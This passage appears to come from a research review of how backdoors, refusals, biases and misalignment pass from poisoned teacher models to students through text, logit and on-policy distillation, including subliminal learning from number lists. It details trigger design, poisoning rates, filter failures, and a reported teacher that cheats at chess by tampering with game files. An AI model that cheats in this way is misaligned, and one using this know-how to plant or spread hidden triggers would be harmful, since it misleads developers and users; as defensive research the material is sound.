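This knowledge passed through both kinds of distillation. Average GPQA scores rose from 26.3% to 31.1% with text distillation on Dolly and by the same amount with logit distillation. ARC-Challenge scores rose from 72.7% to 75.9% with text and to 75.2% with logits. Some of the improvement appeared even when the students trained only on number sequences. GPQA has only 198 questions, so a 5-point gain is about ten questions and could be partly luck. The clearest evidence comes from the smallest Qwen student, which scored 57.3% on ARC-Challenge after text distillation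 if its teacher had trained on the exam and 49.2% if the teacher had not.

Mansurov and colleagues explain the contrast by how widely each property affects the teacher's output. Fine-tuning on exam questions may slightly change the teacher's probabilities on almost every prompt. A backdoor leaves those probabilities nearly unchanged unless the trigger or part of it is present. In 3,000 replies of 100 tokens each, a broad change can affect up to 300,000 tokens. With the invented numbers from the French example, 300 prompts that each contain one trigger word would yield about one French reply, which a student could easily treat as noise.

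In principle, text also carries this information, but with much more noise than logits. A teacher that has a 0.3% probability of answering in French will do so in about 3 of every 1,000 replies, so with enough replies, the student moves toward the same probabilities as in logit distillation. The near-zero transfer from 3,000 replies therefore doesn't show that text distillation would be safe with millions of replies, a realistic number for a large company.

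Differences in measurement may exaggerate the contrast. Mansurov and colleagues score the exams by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so a small shift can turn a wrong answer into a right one. They test for refusals by having the student write its most likely reply, so they miss any increase in the probability of a refusal that doesn't make it more likely than an ordinary answer. In the larger Gemma student, text distillation on Dolly raised the typical probability of each token in the planted refusal from about 4% to 25% on triggered prompts, but the student refused only about 2% of them. The comparison doesn't show whether the rise depends on the trigger.

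The screening company faces a similar choice between single labels and soft labels. If the attacker built the trigger from words that are common in customer requests, soft labels could transfer the backdoor to the student even if no request contained the full trigger. Soft labels are also more useful for ordinary training, so the company would have a good reason to choose them.

### Triggers that fool untouched models

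Earlier attacks on classifiers also reached students through clean data, often with higher success rates. *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* is the best-known attempt with text. It covers five tasks, such as judging reviews and detecting fake news, with teachers of 340 million to 6.7 billion parameters and students of 12 million to 2.7 billion. The attacker, who must know the user's dataset, simulates the distillation with a stand-in student and searches for the trigger words that work best on it. Most of these backdoors succeeded between 60% and nearly 100% of the time in the students. In tests on customer reviews, the success rate of ordinary triggers fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the students.

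Much of this success may not come from the poisoned teacher. The search considers only words that appear in texts of the target category and never in texts of other categories. For reviews, these tend to be words that already suggest a positive opinion, so adding them can change even a clean model's prediction. Cheng and colleagues report that their trigger still works when the teacher is clean. In one set of tests, the success rate rose from about 50% to 90% as the student gave more weight to the teacher's probabilities, which suggests that the teacher adds to the words' own effect.

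In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) found the same problem in image classifiers. They rebuilt the attack of Ge and colleagues and applied its trigger to untouched models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The trigger fooled the untouched teacher 94.4% of the time and the untouched students about as often. Such a trigger exploits a weakness that most classifiers share, so its success in a student is not evidence that a backdoor transferred. On larger photographs from 50 categories, the same trigger hardly affected untouched models. But the poisoned teacher's accuracy on those photographs dropped from 74% to 27%, so few users would choose it.

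For their own attack, Wang and Zhao required a trigger with almost no effect on clean models, and the faint pattern they used fooled those models less than 6% of the time. They fine-tuned a trained teacher on it at a hundredth of the usual learning rate, then distilled the teacher into three smaller students on clean images the attacker had never seen. With logit distillation, the trigger worked 93% to 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 70% to 81% of the time on the larger photographs. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Wang and Zhao suggest that fine-tuning at such a low rate ties the backdoor to features the teacher also uses on ordinary images, so the backdoor leaves a faint trace in the teacher's response to clean data. The composite text trigger relies on the same kind of trace.

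These results show why experiments on language models need to test students of clean teachers with the trigger present. For harmful requests, De Muri and colleagues report results from such students only without the trigger, so the trigger words themselves could cause some of the effect. This objection is weak for the switch to French, because a few common English words are unlikely to make a clean model change language.

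### When the teacher's text shows the behavior

Text distillation can pass a planted behavior to the student when that behavior appears in the training replies. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) planted advertisements for a fictitious company in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 teacher and used text distillation to train a 2-billion-parameter student. The attack has no trigger phrase. In the targeted version, the teacher learned to advertise only when summarizing product reviews, from just 25 poisoned examples among 10,000. In the untargeted version, the attacker uses 50 poisoned examples from many tasks, aiming to make the advertisements appear everywhere.

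| Version and task | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Targeted, other tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Untargeted, tasks in the distillation data | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Untargeted, new tasks | 5.6% | 33.4% |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that distillation amplifies the bias. For review summaries the evidence is weak, because the difference of 7.5 points is no larger than the variation between runs. The increase on new tasks is much larger, and the student's training data offers a simple explanation. Only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples contained an advertisement. The student trained on 5,000 of the teacher's replies, and about 3,500 of those contained one if the teacher advertised as often as it did in the tests. The student was therefore much more likely than the teacher to learn to advertise in general.

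The targeted version behaves much like a backdoor, with a type of task in place of a trigger word. The student learned this condition from text and never advertised outside review summaries. So a conditional behavior can pass easily through text if the condition is common in the user's data and the teacher acts on it there. Logit distillation raised the advertising rates by at most 4 points, whereas in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments it raised hidden refusals from about 1% to 57.5%.

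The bias also passed between model families. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2 teacher advertised in 93.2% of its review summaries, and its 2-billion-parameter Gemma student did so in 97.2%. A user who read a few dozen of the teacher's summaries would repeatedly see the same unfamiliar company. With the composite trigger, a user would notice almost nothing in the teacher's replies.

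## Distillation when a few training prompts contain the trigger

If an attacker can add prompts containing the trigger to the student's training data, as anyone with an account can at the screening company, the trigger doesn't need to be made of common words. The teacher's responses to those prompts will contain the planted behavior, and a student can learn it even from text. But the student may learn a different rule from its teacher's, because a few triggered examples fit many rules.

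### Which strings cause a refusal

Sumit and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and varied its position. They trained teachers to give a fixed refusal whenever a request contained a short meaningless string, which appeared at a random place between words for some teachers and always at the end for others. The teachers were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion. The students came from the same families, with 0.5 billion parameters for Qwen and 1 billion for Llama and Gemma. The researchers trained three teachers per family for each position, which gave nine teacher–student pairs per position.

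Each student trained on 3,000 everyday requests, 150 of which (5%) contained the trigger. Half of the loss came from the teacher's text and half from its probabilities. The researchers tested the students on 120 new requests, to which they added the trigger, one of six control strings of the same length, or nothing.

The Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger refused 96% of requests with the trigger and 51% of requests with a control string, so their selectivity was 0.45. Their students refused 16% with the trigger and 19% with the control string, a selectivity of −0.03. The students also refused 12% of requests with no added string. They had become slightly more likely to refuse in general but had not learned to recognize the trigger.

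To see what the teacher contributed, Sumit and colleagues trained other students on the same requests without a teacher. The table gives average selectivity.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Student with teacher | Student without teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Qwen, end | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, random | 0.612 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Llama, end | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
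| Gemma, random | 0.858 | 0.537 | 0.098 |
| Gemma, end | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |

Randomly placed triggers lost selectivity in all nine pairs, but not always for the same reason. The backdoor barely transferred in Qwen, while in Gemma it transferred and became broader. The Gemma students still refused 79% of requests with the trigger, but they also refused 26% of requests with control strings, up from 14% in the teachers.

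When the trigger came at the end of the request, all six Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers, which gave the attacker a more precise backdoor. The Qwen teachers refused almost any request with an odd ending, whereas their students refused 95% of requests with the trigger and 44% of those with a control string. The Llama students refused only 6% of requests with a control string. The Gemma teachers were already selective, and two of their students were less selective than they were, while the third was more selective.

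### What the teacher adds

The students without a teacher were still trained on the planted refusal for the 150 triggered requests, along with human answers to the other 2,850. This setup represents an attacker who controls whole training examples, not just prompts.

Those 150 examples were nearly enough to teach Llama and Gemma a trigger at the end of the prompt. The three Llama teachers had selectivities from 0.09 to 0.61, but their students all scored near 0.91. The students apparently learned from the examples which strings count as the trigger, rather than copying their teachers' looser rule.

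The small Qwen student did need its teacher, refusing about 10% of triggered requests without one and 95% with one. Another group of Qwen students, trained on the teacher's text but not its probabilities, refused 62%. Their selectivity was 0.398, about three quarters of the way from the selectivity with no teacher to that with full distillation.

The teachers' text helped surprisingly much, given that both datasets had the same refusal for triggered requests and differed only in their answers to clean requests. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student can fit text from a related model more easily than text written by people, which leaves a small student more capacity to learn the rare examples. The average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teachers' text and 1.9 to 2.1 on the human answers. If this explanation is right, text from a clean teacher, combined with the same 150 refusals,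 would have worked about as well. They did not run that comparison, so the teacher's text may have helped the student learn the backdoor without containing information about it.

In Llama and Gemma, the teacher mattered more when the trigger was placed randomly than when it was at the end. Gemma students reached a selectivity of 0.537 with a teacher and 0.098 without one. Qwen students, with or without a teacher, did not learn to recognize a randomly placed trigger. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a trigger at the end gives a consistent signal because its surroundings are always the same, while a randomly placed trigger appears in 150 different contexts. They consider this explanation plausible, but their design does not establish it.

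### Where the trigger works, and how many examples it takes

The training data also determined where in a request the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger only at the end of requests still refused 44% to 89% of requests when it appeared between other words. Their students refused only 10% to 14% when it appeared between other words, but 85% to 88% when it was at the end. Someone who learned about the trigger by studying the teacher and then tested the student with it in the middle of a sentence might conclude that the student had almost no backdoor.

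Sumit and colleagues varied trigger exposure only for Qwen. With the trigger at the end of 60 prompts (2%), students refused 7% of triggered requests. With 150 prompts (5%) they refused 95%, and with 300 (10%) they refused 98%. Refusals rose much faster with exposure than the ridge-regression formula from the theory section predicts. If the formula gives 7% at 2% exposure, it gives only 16% at 5%. The formula assumes a fixed representation, whereas these students updated all their weights and could learn to represent the trigger better during training.

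In Qwen, the students never learned to respond selectively to the randomly placed trigger. At 10% exposure, they refused 35% of requests with the trigger and 34% of those with a control string. They also refused 20% of unaltered requests, so a user might notice this failed backdoor more readily than a working one.

All of these runs used 3,000 prompts, so they can't show whether the number of triggered prompts or their share matters. If the number matters, 150 triggered prompts might be enough to transfer the backdoor even in a large company's dataset of 3 million, where they would make up 0.005%. Sumit and colleagues cite earlier poisoning research that found the number mattered more.

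They also tried an ordinary sentence about regulations as the trigger, again at the end of the request. The Qwen students refused at least 95% of requests with the sentence, but their refusals with other added sentences rose from the teachers' 45% to 56%. Much of this increase came from sentences about the reply, such as a request for a clear explanation. Users write such sentences all the time, so this backdoor would cause many unexplained refusals. (The section on student size discusses a small comparison of 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama students from the same study.)

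### When the student writes the training text

In on-policy distillation, the student trains on its own replies instead of copying the teacher's. Suppose the student receives a harmful request with the trigger and begins its reply with "Sorry," to which it gave a probability of 95%. The backdoored teacher gives "Sorry" 2% and "Sure" 95%. The reverse divergence, D(S‖T), is large because the student gives a high probability to a word that has a low probability under the teacher. Training reduces the divergence by moving the student's probability from "Sorry" to "Sure," even though neither model has written anything harmful.

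Fu and colleagues tested this with four teacher-student pairs: Llama 3.2 3B with 3B and 1B students, Qwen2.5 7B with a 1.5B student, and Qwen3 32B with an 8B student (B means billion parameters). No teacher was smaller than its student. Each teacher showed the planted behavior at least 85% of the time with the trigger and at most 10% without it. The trigger was an uncommon word in a harmless background sentence, at no fixed position.

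The students made one pass through about 10,000 prompts. When 0.5% of the prompts, or about 50, contained the trigger, the attack success rate for harmful answers was already between 31.7% and 71.7%, depending on the teacher-student pair. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama student with a teacher of the same size, the researchers compared on-policy distillation with three offline methods, in which the teacher writes the training text in advance. Every method used the same number of prompts, 2% of which contained the trigger, and about the same number of training tokens.

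| Method | Attack success rate | False trigger rate | Conditional gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 points |
| Teacher's text only | 56.7% | 6.7% | 50.0 points |
| Teacher's text and probabilities, D(T‖S) | 61.7% | 8.3% | 53.3 points |
| Teacher's text and probabilities, D(S‖T) | 53.3% | 16.7% | 36.7 points |

The method in the last row uses the same divergence as on-policy distillation but has the lowest success rate. On-policy distillation's stronger transfer therefore seems to come from training on the student's own text, not from the divergence. The size of the difference is uncertain because success rates in the on-policy runs had a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the published figures are consistent with a test of only about 40 requests per run.

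Behaviors other than harmful answers also transferred. At 2% exposure, a backdoor that changed positive film reviews to negative succeeded more than 90% of the time in every student, mostly with false trigger rates below 5%. A backdoor that made the student write like a pirate succeeded 69% to 77% of the time.

Fu and colleagues tried to block the backdoor by discarding the student's harmful answers during training, but attack success still rose with exposure in much the same way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found something similar for teachers that were broadly misaligned, with no trigger. With Llama 3.1 8B as both teacher and student, on-policy distillation on harmless prompts raised misaligned answers from 6.7% to 67.2%, compared with 57.6% for text distillation. In a separate test, removing the 15% to 20% of student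 answers that looked misaligned made no difference. These filters remove only harmful text, and the teacher's probabilities on harmless text also change the student.

### Removing the teacher's reaction to the trigger

The teacher's probabilities could pass on the backdoor because the teacher reacts to the trigger or because it weakens the student's refusals in general. Fu and colleagues separated these possibilities by pairing each triggered prompt with a clean version with the same meaning. At each point in the student's answer, they calculated the teacher's log-probabilities for both versions and trained the student on the average, so the training signal was the same with or without the trigger.

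For example, suppose the teacher gives "Sure" a probability of 90% with the trigger and 1% without it, and "Sorry" gets the rest. Averaging the logarithms of each word's two probabilities, then converting back and rescaling to add up to 100%, gives "Sure" 23%. The student trains toward 23% in both cases, so this target doesn't teach it to respond differently to the trigger. In the experiment, the conditional gap fell to nearly zero for all four pairs.

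The triggered prompts were still in the training data, so this result also shows that the prompts alone do not create the backdoor. It is compatible with the results of Sumit and colleagues, whose students without a teacher trained on the planted answers as well as the prompts.

In another version, Fu and colleagues kept the size of the teacher's reaction but reversed its direction for half of the pairs, so that the clean prompt received the signal for the triggered one and vice versa. The conditional gap shrank again and in some cases became negative. A large reaction is therefore not enough, and it has to favor the same behavior every time the trigger appears. (The researchers built a defense on this finding, which the section on defenses covers.)

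### Why a backdoor can appear late

The amount of training can matter as much as the number of triggered prompts. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to make students refuse harmful requests. Their Qwen2.5 teachers refused almost all harmful requests but answered about 90% of them when the trigger was present. The training set had 1,000 clean prompts and 10 to 100 with the trigger. The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter student, trained from a teacher of the same size, gave harmful answers to triggered requests after 4, 8 and 12 passes through the data.

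| Triggered prompts | 4 passes | 8 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 44.7% |
| 30 | 2.2% | 66.1% | 73.2% |
| 50 | 16.0% | 73.7% | 67.0% |

After 16 passes, the student with 10 triggered prompts gave harmful answers about 67% of the time. Twelve passes through 10 triggered prompts and four passes through 30 both expose the student to the trigger 120 times, but the rate of harmful answers was 44.7% after the twelve passes and 2.2% after the four. The length of training therefore matters separately from the total number of exposures.

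Before distillation, the student gave harmful answers to about a third of requests, with or without the trigger. With 10 triggered training prompts, both rates were about 2% after eight passes. Even someone who knew the trigger would have concluded then that the student was safe. Harmful answers later returned for triggered requests but stayed at about 3% for the others. On triggered requests, the student's preferred next word had been slowly moving toward the teacher's before its answers changed.

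The harmful answers may be less useful to an attacker than these rates suggest. In both examples that Luo and colleagues print, the student treats the trigger as an acronym and bases an absurd plan for the crime on it.

*As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper version of this delay in models that take images as well as text. The trigger is a faint texture in the image, and the planted behavior is a refusal to describe the image. With a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student, the attack success rate was zero at exposures of up to 10% and jumped to 99.4% at 12.5%. All six teacher-student pairs in the study had such a threshold, but none had a teacher smaller than its student. With offline methods, the success rate rose gradually.

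The paper explains the threshold with a short derivation. Let p be the total probability that the student gives to words that begin a refusal, and let z = log(p / (1 − p)) be its log-odds. Let h be the teacher's log-odds for the same words. (The full version adds a correction for how each model divides probability within the two groups of words.) Each update then changes z in proportion to

p · (1 − p) · (h − z).

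When p is close to zero, so is the update, however strongly the teacher favors a refusal. The training needed to get the change started is roughly proportional to 1 / (p · (h − z)), using the student's initial values. If the teacher refuses triggered inputs 95% of the time, a student that starts with a 0.1% chance of refusing needs about 30 times as much training on them as one that starts at 5%. As p rises, the updates grow and the change speeds up. The student also begins to write refusals, and the teacher's probabilities then reinforce the rest of each refusal.

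In offline distillation, the student trains on the teacher's refusals, so it does not face this initial barrier. The formula may also explain why on-policy transfer started so early in Fu and colleagues' experiments with text. A chat model has some chance of answering a harmful request, but almost no chance of refusing to describe an ordinary photograph. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the clean prompts taught the student to refuse. This probably also lowered its chance of giving a harmful answer to triggered requests, which would have delayed the backdoor.

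Software for on-policy distillation often compares the two models on only some tokens to save computation, and the choice of tokens affects the result. Luo and colleagues found that the backdoor usually appeared earlier when the loss used the student's 4 or 16 most likely tokens than when it used only the token the student had written. In the image study, using the teacher's 10 most likely tokens at an exposure of only 2.5% made a 3-billion-parameter student refuse 100% of both triggered and clean images, so its conditional gap was zero.

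A mismatch between teacher and student also seems to slow transfer. Luo and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter student with teachers of two sizes. With 30 triggered prompts and eight passes, it gave harmful answers to 66.1% of triggered requests when the teacher was also a 3-billion-parameter model, but to only 0.5% when the teacher had 7 billion parameters. With 100 triggered prompts, the rate with the larger teacher rose to 52.3%. A weak supervisor also differs from its student, so a backdoor might transfer more slowly from a small model to a large one.

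*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) notes that Luo and colleagues' attack requires both a compromised teacher and triggered prompts, and is not evidence that backdoors form by themselves under clean supervision. In the image study, the researchers tried to transfer a backdoor without triggered prompts. They used a faint texture across the whole image as the trigger and trained the teacher to keep answering normally while giving refusals a higher probability. Students trained on ordinary public images still acquired a weaker backdoor. The researchers suggest that natural images share some of the texture's features, but they say the mechanism remains unclear. If they are right, the texture would be a visual counterpart to De Muri and colleagues' triggers made of common words.

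### On-policy distillation from small teachers to large students

Developers can now also use on-policy distillation to train a strong student from a weaker teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with the help of smaller models, including a 4-billion-parameter math specialist trained with reinforcement learning. The specialist averaged 48.8% across four math competitions, while the student initially averaged 17.0%. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the specialist raised the student to 46.5%, so a small teacher's probabilities can change a larger student a great deal.

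Their own method, W2S-OPD, raised the student to 51.8%, above the specialist. It uses the difference between two small models instead of imitating one. At each token, it builds an artificial teacher with the logits

z_base + α · (z₊ − z₋).

Here z_base comes from a frozen copy of the student before training, z₊ from the better small model, and z₋ from the worse one, and α sets the strength of the change. In the math experiment, z₋ came from the specialist before its reinforcement learning, so the difference represented what that training had added. The student also improved, from 17.0% to 23.0%, when the method used two general models of 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters that were both worse at math than the student. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) describes a related method, in which the student learns from automatically checked answers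 and the teacher strengthens only the updates that agree with its own improvement.

A brief search of preprints found no test of these methods with a compromised small model. Yu and colleagues tested math, programming, science knowledge and instruction following, but not safety.

Suppose the trigger raises the specialist's log-odds of beginning with "Sure" instead of "Sorry" by 5 and does not affect the other small model. Under the formula, if α is 1, the artificial teacher's log-odds also rise by 5. A student that originally gave "Sure" a probability of 1% would then train toward 60%, while a student that refused more firmly, with an initial probability of 0.01%, would train toward only 1.5%. A strong student's own safety training could therefore protect it from a backdoor of moderate strength, although a larger α would weaken that protection.

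The result also depends on which of the two small models was tampered with. If a company downloads a tampered specialist and compares it with a clean model, the subtraction leaves the trigger's effect intact. If it downloads a tampered general model and trains its own specialist from it, both small models may react to the trigger the same way, in which case the subtraction would cancel most of the effect.

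## Behavior passed on through unrelated or filtered teacher text

In most of the experiments so far, a careful user could have found a trace of the backdoor in the training data, such as a trigger word or a planted reply. Subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues first described in 2025, leaves no such trace. *Nature* published their paper in April 2026.

### A preference learned from numbers

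In the best-known experiment, the teacher is a chat model with a hidden instruction to love owls. The experimenters show it a few three-digit numbers and ask for up to ten more. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists. This student then often names the owl as its favorite animal.

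*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with Qwen2.5 7B as both teacher and student. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with rank-1 LoRA chose the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarize it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, imitating the teacher's outputs moves such a student in a direction aligned with the teacher. A simplified version of the argument fits in a few lines. Let d be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher. On a given input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about J·d, where J holds the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. The student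 starts from the original weights and takes a small step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs. That step is proportional to Jᵀ·J·d, and its dot product with d is

d · (Jᵀ·J·d) = ‖J·d‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If d came from one small training step toward loving owls, imitating the teacher on numbers either moves the student toward loving owls too or has no effect.

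The same formula fits Mansurov and colleagues' explanation of why a backdoor is harder to pass on than a broad change. The quantity ‖J·d‖² measures how much the teacher's change affects its outputs on the training inputs, and it is close to zero for a well-hidden backdoor when those inputs don't contain the trigger.

Some of the signal lies in which numbers the teacher produces most often. Tang and colleagues replaced all the numbers in the teacher's lists with random draws that matched how often the teacher started a list with each number. The random lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the original effect between Pythia models with 160 million parameters, but only 5% to 36% between OLMo models with 1 billion parameters. For the OLMo models, the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt probably matters more.

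The number of different lists also matters. With 500,000 different lists, Feng and colleagues found strong transfer even under full fine-tuning. Repeating 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect in students trained with high-rank LoRA. The researchers suggest that a student with few examples and many free parameters can memorize the lists, while a more constrained student more easily learns the general shift behind them. LoRA therefore strengthens this kind of transfer, although it often weakens standard poisoning attacks.

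### A backdoor in lists of numbers

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a teacher model can pass a conditional rule to a student through lists of numbers, using Qwen3.5 9B for both. The teacher was trained to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name. Its training data had 226 prompts with female names, answered in French, and 226 with male names and 2,057 with no name, answered in English. On average, three separately trained teachers answered in French for 95.5% of prompts with female names, and never for other prompts.

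Each teacher then continued 200,000 lists of numbers. The researchers kept about 90,000 continuations to which the teacher assigned a much higher probability than the original model did. This selection strengthens the signal, so an attacker who supplies only the teacher would probably get a weaker result. The students trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 29 tokens that can appear in a list. This training included no names or French.

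The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on 0.0% of prompts with male names or no name. Male names are natural control strings, so the conditional gap and the selectivity are both 23.5 points. The students also answered in French for female names that the teacher had not trained on (20.2%) and for a new phrasing of the prompt (17.3%).

This seems to contradict the simplest linear model in the theory section, where a student cannot learn to respond to a feature that never appears in its training data. But Qwen already recognizes female names and can write French, so the student only has to learn to link the two. Some of the weights that encode this link in the teacher evidently also affect how it continues a list of numbers. A rare meaningless string might be harder to pass on this way, because the original model has no existing category for it.

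The effect was fragile. The three students' rates were 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% when LoRA changed only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. When LoRA also changed the other main layers, the rate never exceeded 1.0% at rank 8 and reached 3.5% at rank 1.

A student can also change a lot even if it almost never shows the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues measured how much a female name raised the log-probability of a French answer relative to an English one. The shift was 42.1 in the teachers and 12.0 in the students. The student that answered in French 15.0% of the time had a shift of 10.0, which multiplies the odds of a French answer by about 22,000. If those odds start low enough, a student with a shift of that size might never answer in French in an ordinary test.

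The backdoor could also pass through text alone, but this took far more data. One student trained on 4.5 million lists without the teacher's probabilities. It first gave a French answer to a prompt with a female name after about 3.4 million examples. The share of these prompts it answered in French peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. It again gave no French answers to prompts with male names.

This helps to explain why Mansurov and colleagues saw almost no refusals after text distillation on 3,000 replies. Dubiński and colleagues' student needed 3.4 million examples, more than a thousand times as many, before the backdoor appeared in its answers. A small experiment would have missed the backdoor, even though the signal was in the data. The two experiments used different models, triggers and planted behaviors, and the text result comes from one student, so 3.4 million is not a general threshold.

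In the run with text alone, the teacher was the original model with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to its internal activations at the end of every prompt. The vector was the same whether or not the prompt contained a female name, so later layers must have combined it with the name to produce the conditional rule. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning generally works by passing on such a vector. Other experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a single vector does not explain all of the transfer. They taught a teacher to count letters, and a student trained on its answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best single steering vector they could find reached 48.8%.

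A backdoored behavior can also pass to a student without remaining tied to its trigger. In an informal experiment described on a forum, two researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to talk about owls when a prompt began with a common word. This teacher then answered ordinary prompts that didn't include the trigger, and the researchers removed every reply that mentioned the trigger, owls or related words. They fine-tuned student models from the original Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining replies. The students named the owl as their favorite animal more often than control students did, even without the trigger. Adding the trigger seemed, if anything, to make them choose owls less often, and other words in its place raised or lowered the rate without a clear pattern.

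The students showed a stronger general preference for owls but had no working backdoor. The teacher may be the reason, because it discussed owls in several of the discarded replies to prompts without the trigger. By contrast, Dubiński and colleagues' teachers never answered in French unless the prompt contained a female name, and neither did their students.

### Unsafe behavior from harmless text

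Subliminal learning can also make a student less safe. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) mainly used Qwen2.5 7B as both teacher and student. In one experiment, they instructed the teacher to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. On 300 open-ended questions, students of a normal teacher gave unsafe answers 2.0% of the time. Students of the evil teacher did so 10.7% of the time after training on 10,000 lists, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000.

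These students expressed more sinister opinions, but their probability of opening with a refusal barely changed on a standard set of harmful requests. A company that tested only refusals would have missed the problem.

Dubiński and colleagues also used a teacher that cheats at chess by tampering with the game's files. The teacher and student were both Qwen3.6 27B. After training on the teacher's probabilities for 100,000 lists of numbers, students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers without this tendency did so in at most 7.3% of games.

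Askin and colleagues separated the teacher's influence from that of the training text. Their teachers gave misaligned (unsafe, false or unhelpful) answers after fine-tuning on one kind of task in one field, such as medical advice. The student started from the same original model and trained on harmless prompts by text, logit or on-policy distillation. A judge model removed misaligned answers from the teacher's text before training.

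All three methods passed on misalignment. For Llama 3.1 8B, logit distillation had the strongest effect, producing 71.5% misaligned answers, compared with an average of 83.3% for the teachers.

The choice of prompts strongly affected how much of the teachers' behavior passed to the students. When the same teachers supervised students on math problems instead of varied everyday requests, the rates fell to between 24.5% and 31.8%, even though there were six times as many prompts. These rates were still well above the original model's 6.7%. Askin and colleagues suggest that harmless text controls how much of the teacher's behavior gets through.

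The teacher determined where the misalignment appeared. The researchers used two Qwen3 14B models, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on sports summaries. They varied which model wrote the text and which supplied the probabilities that the student learned to match. The table gives the student's rate of misaligned answers on four kinds of request.

| Probabilities from | Text from | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Financial tutoring |
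|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutor | Medical tutor | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutor | Sports summarizer | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summarizer | Medical tutor | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summarizer | Sports summarizer | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

Changing the source of the text made little difference, but changing the source of the probabilities changed the whole pattern. Someone who inspects only the text therefore learns little about what a student will pick up in logit distillation. (The influence also works in the other direction, since an aligned teacher can restore a misaligned student, as the section on defenses discusses.)

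### When teacher and student have different base models

A small teacher and a larger student cannot start from the same weights, so the argument with d and J gives no guarantee for them. Several direct tests across base models found no transfer. Cloud and colleagues could not pass a preference for owls from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for three animals in both directions between OLMo 3 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and no student's preference rose by more than 1.3 points above its original level. Dubiński and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on answers from their letter-counting teacher, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model. The student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a student of an untrained teacher. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

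Tang and colleagues did find transfer between different models, though it was usually much weaker. They trained many students on number lists and counted those that favored the target animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When a 160-million-parameter Pythia model taught a 410-million-parameter one, or the reverse, 18% passed, with a median gain of 1.9 points. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

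On-policy distillation worked better from small models to large ones than the reverse. The 160-million-parameter model passed on a preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but learned little from any of them. The training text did not mention bears, but the teacher could still assign probability to "bear" as the next token. In a related test with a 410-million-parameter student, Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, and almost no transfer remained. So the small teacher seems to have passed on its preference mainly by raising the probabilities of animal names, which is easier to understand than a signal hidden in unrelated numbers.

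The screening company's large model is therefore unlikely to pick up the rare-word rule from labels on unrelated requests. The two models differ, and each label carries at most one bit of information, while a list of ten three-digit numbers can carry about 100 bits. The company would face a different risk if it also trained the large model on replies or explanations that the small model wrote.

### Filtered text that changes a stronger model

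In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed a preference from a smaller teacher, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, to a student from another model family. The main student was GPT-4.1, which is by far the more capable model, although OpenAI has not published its size.

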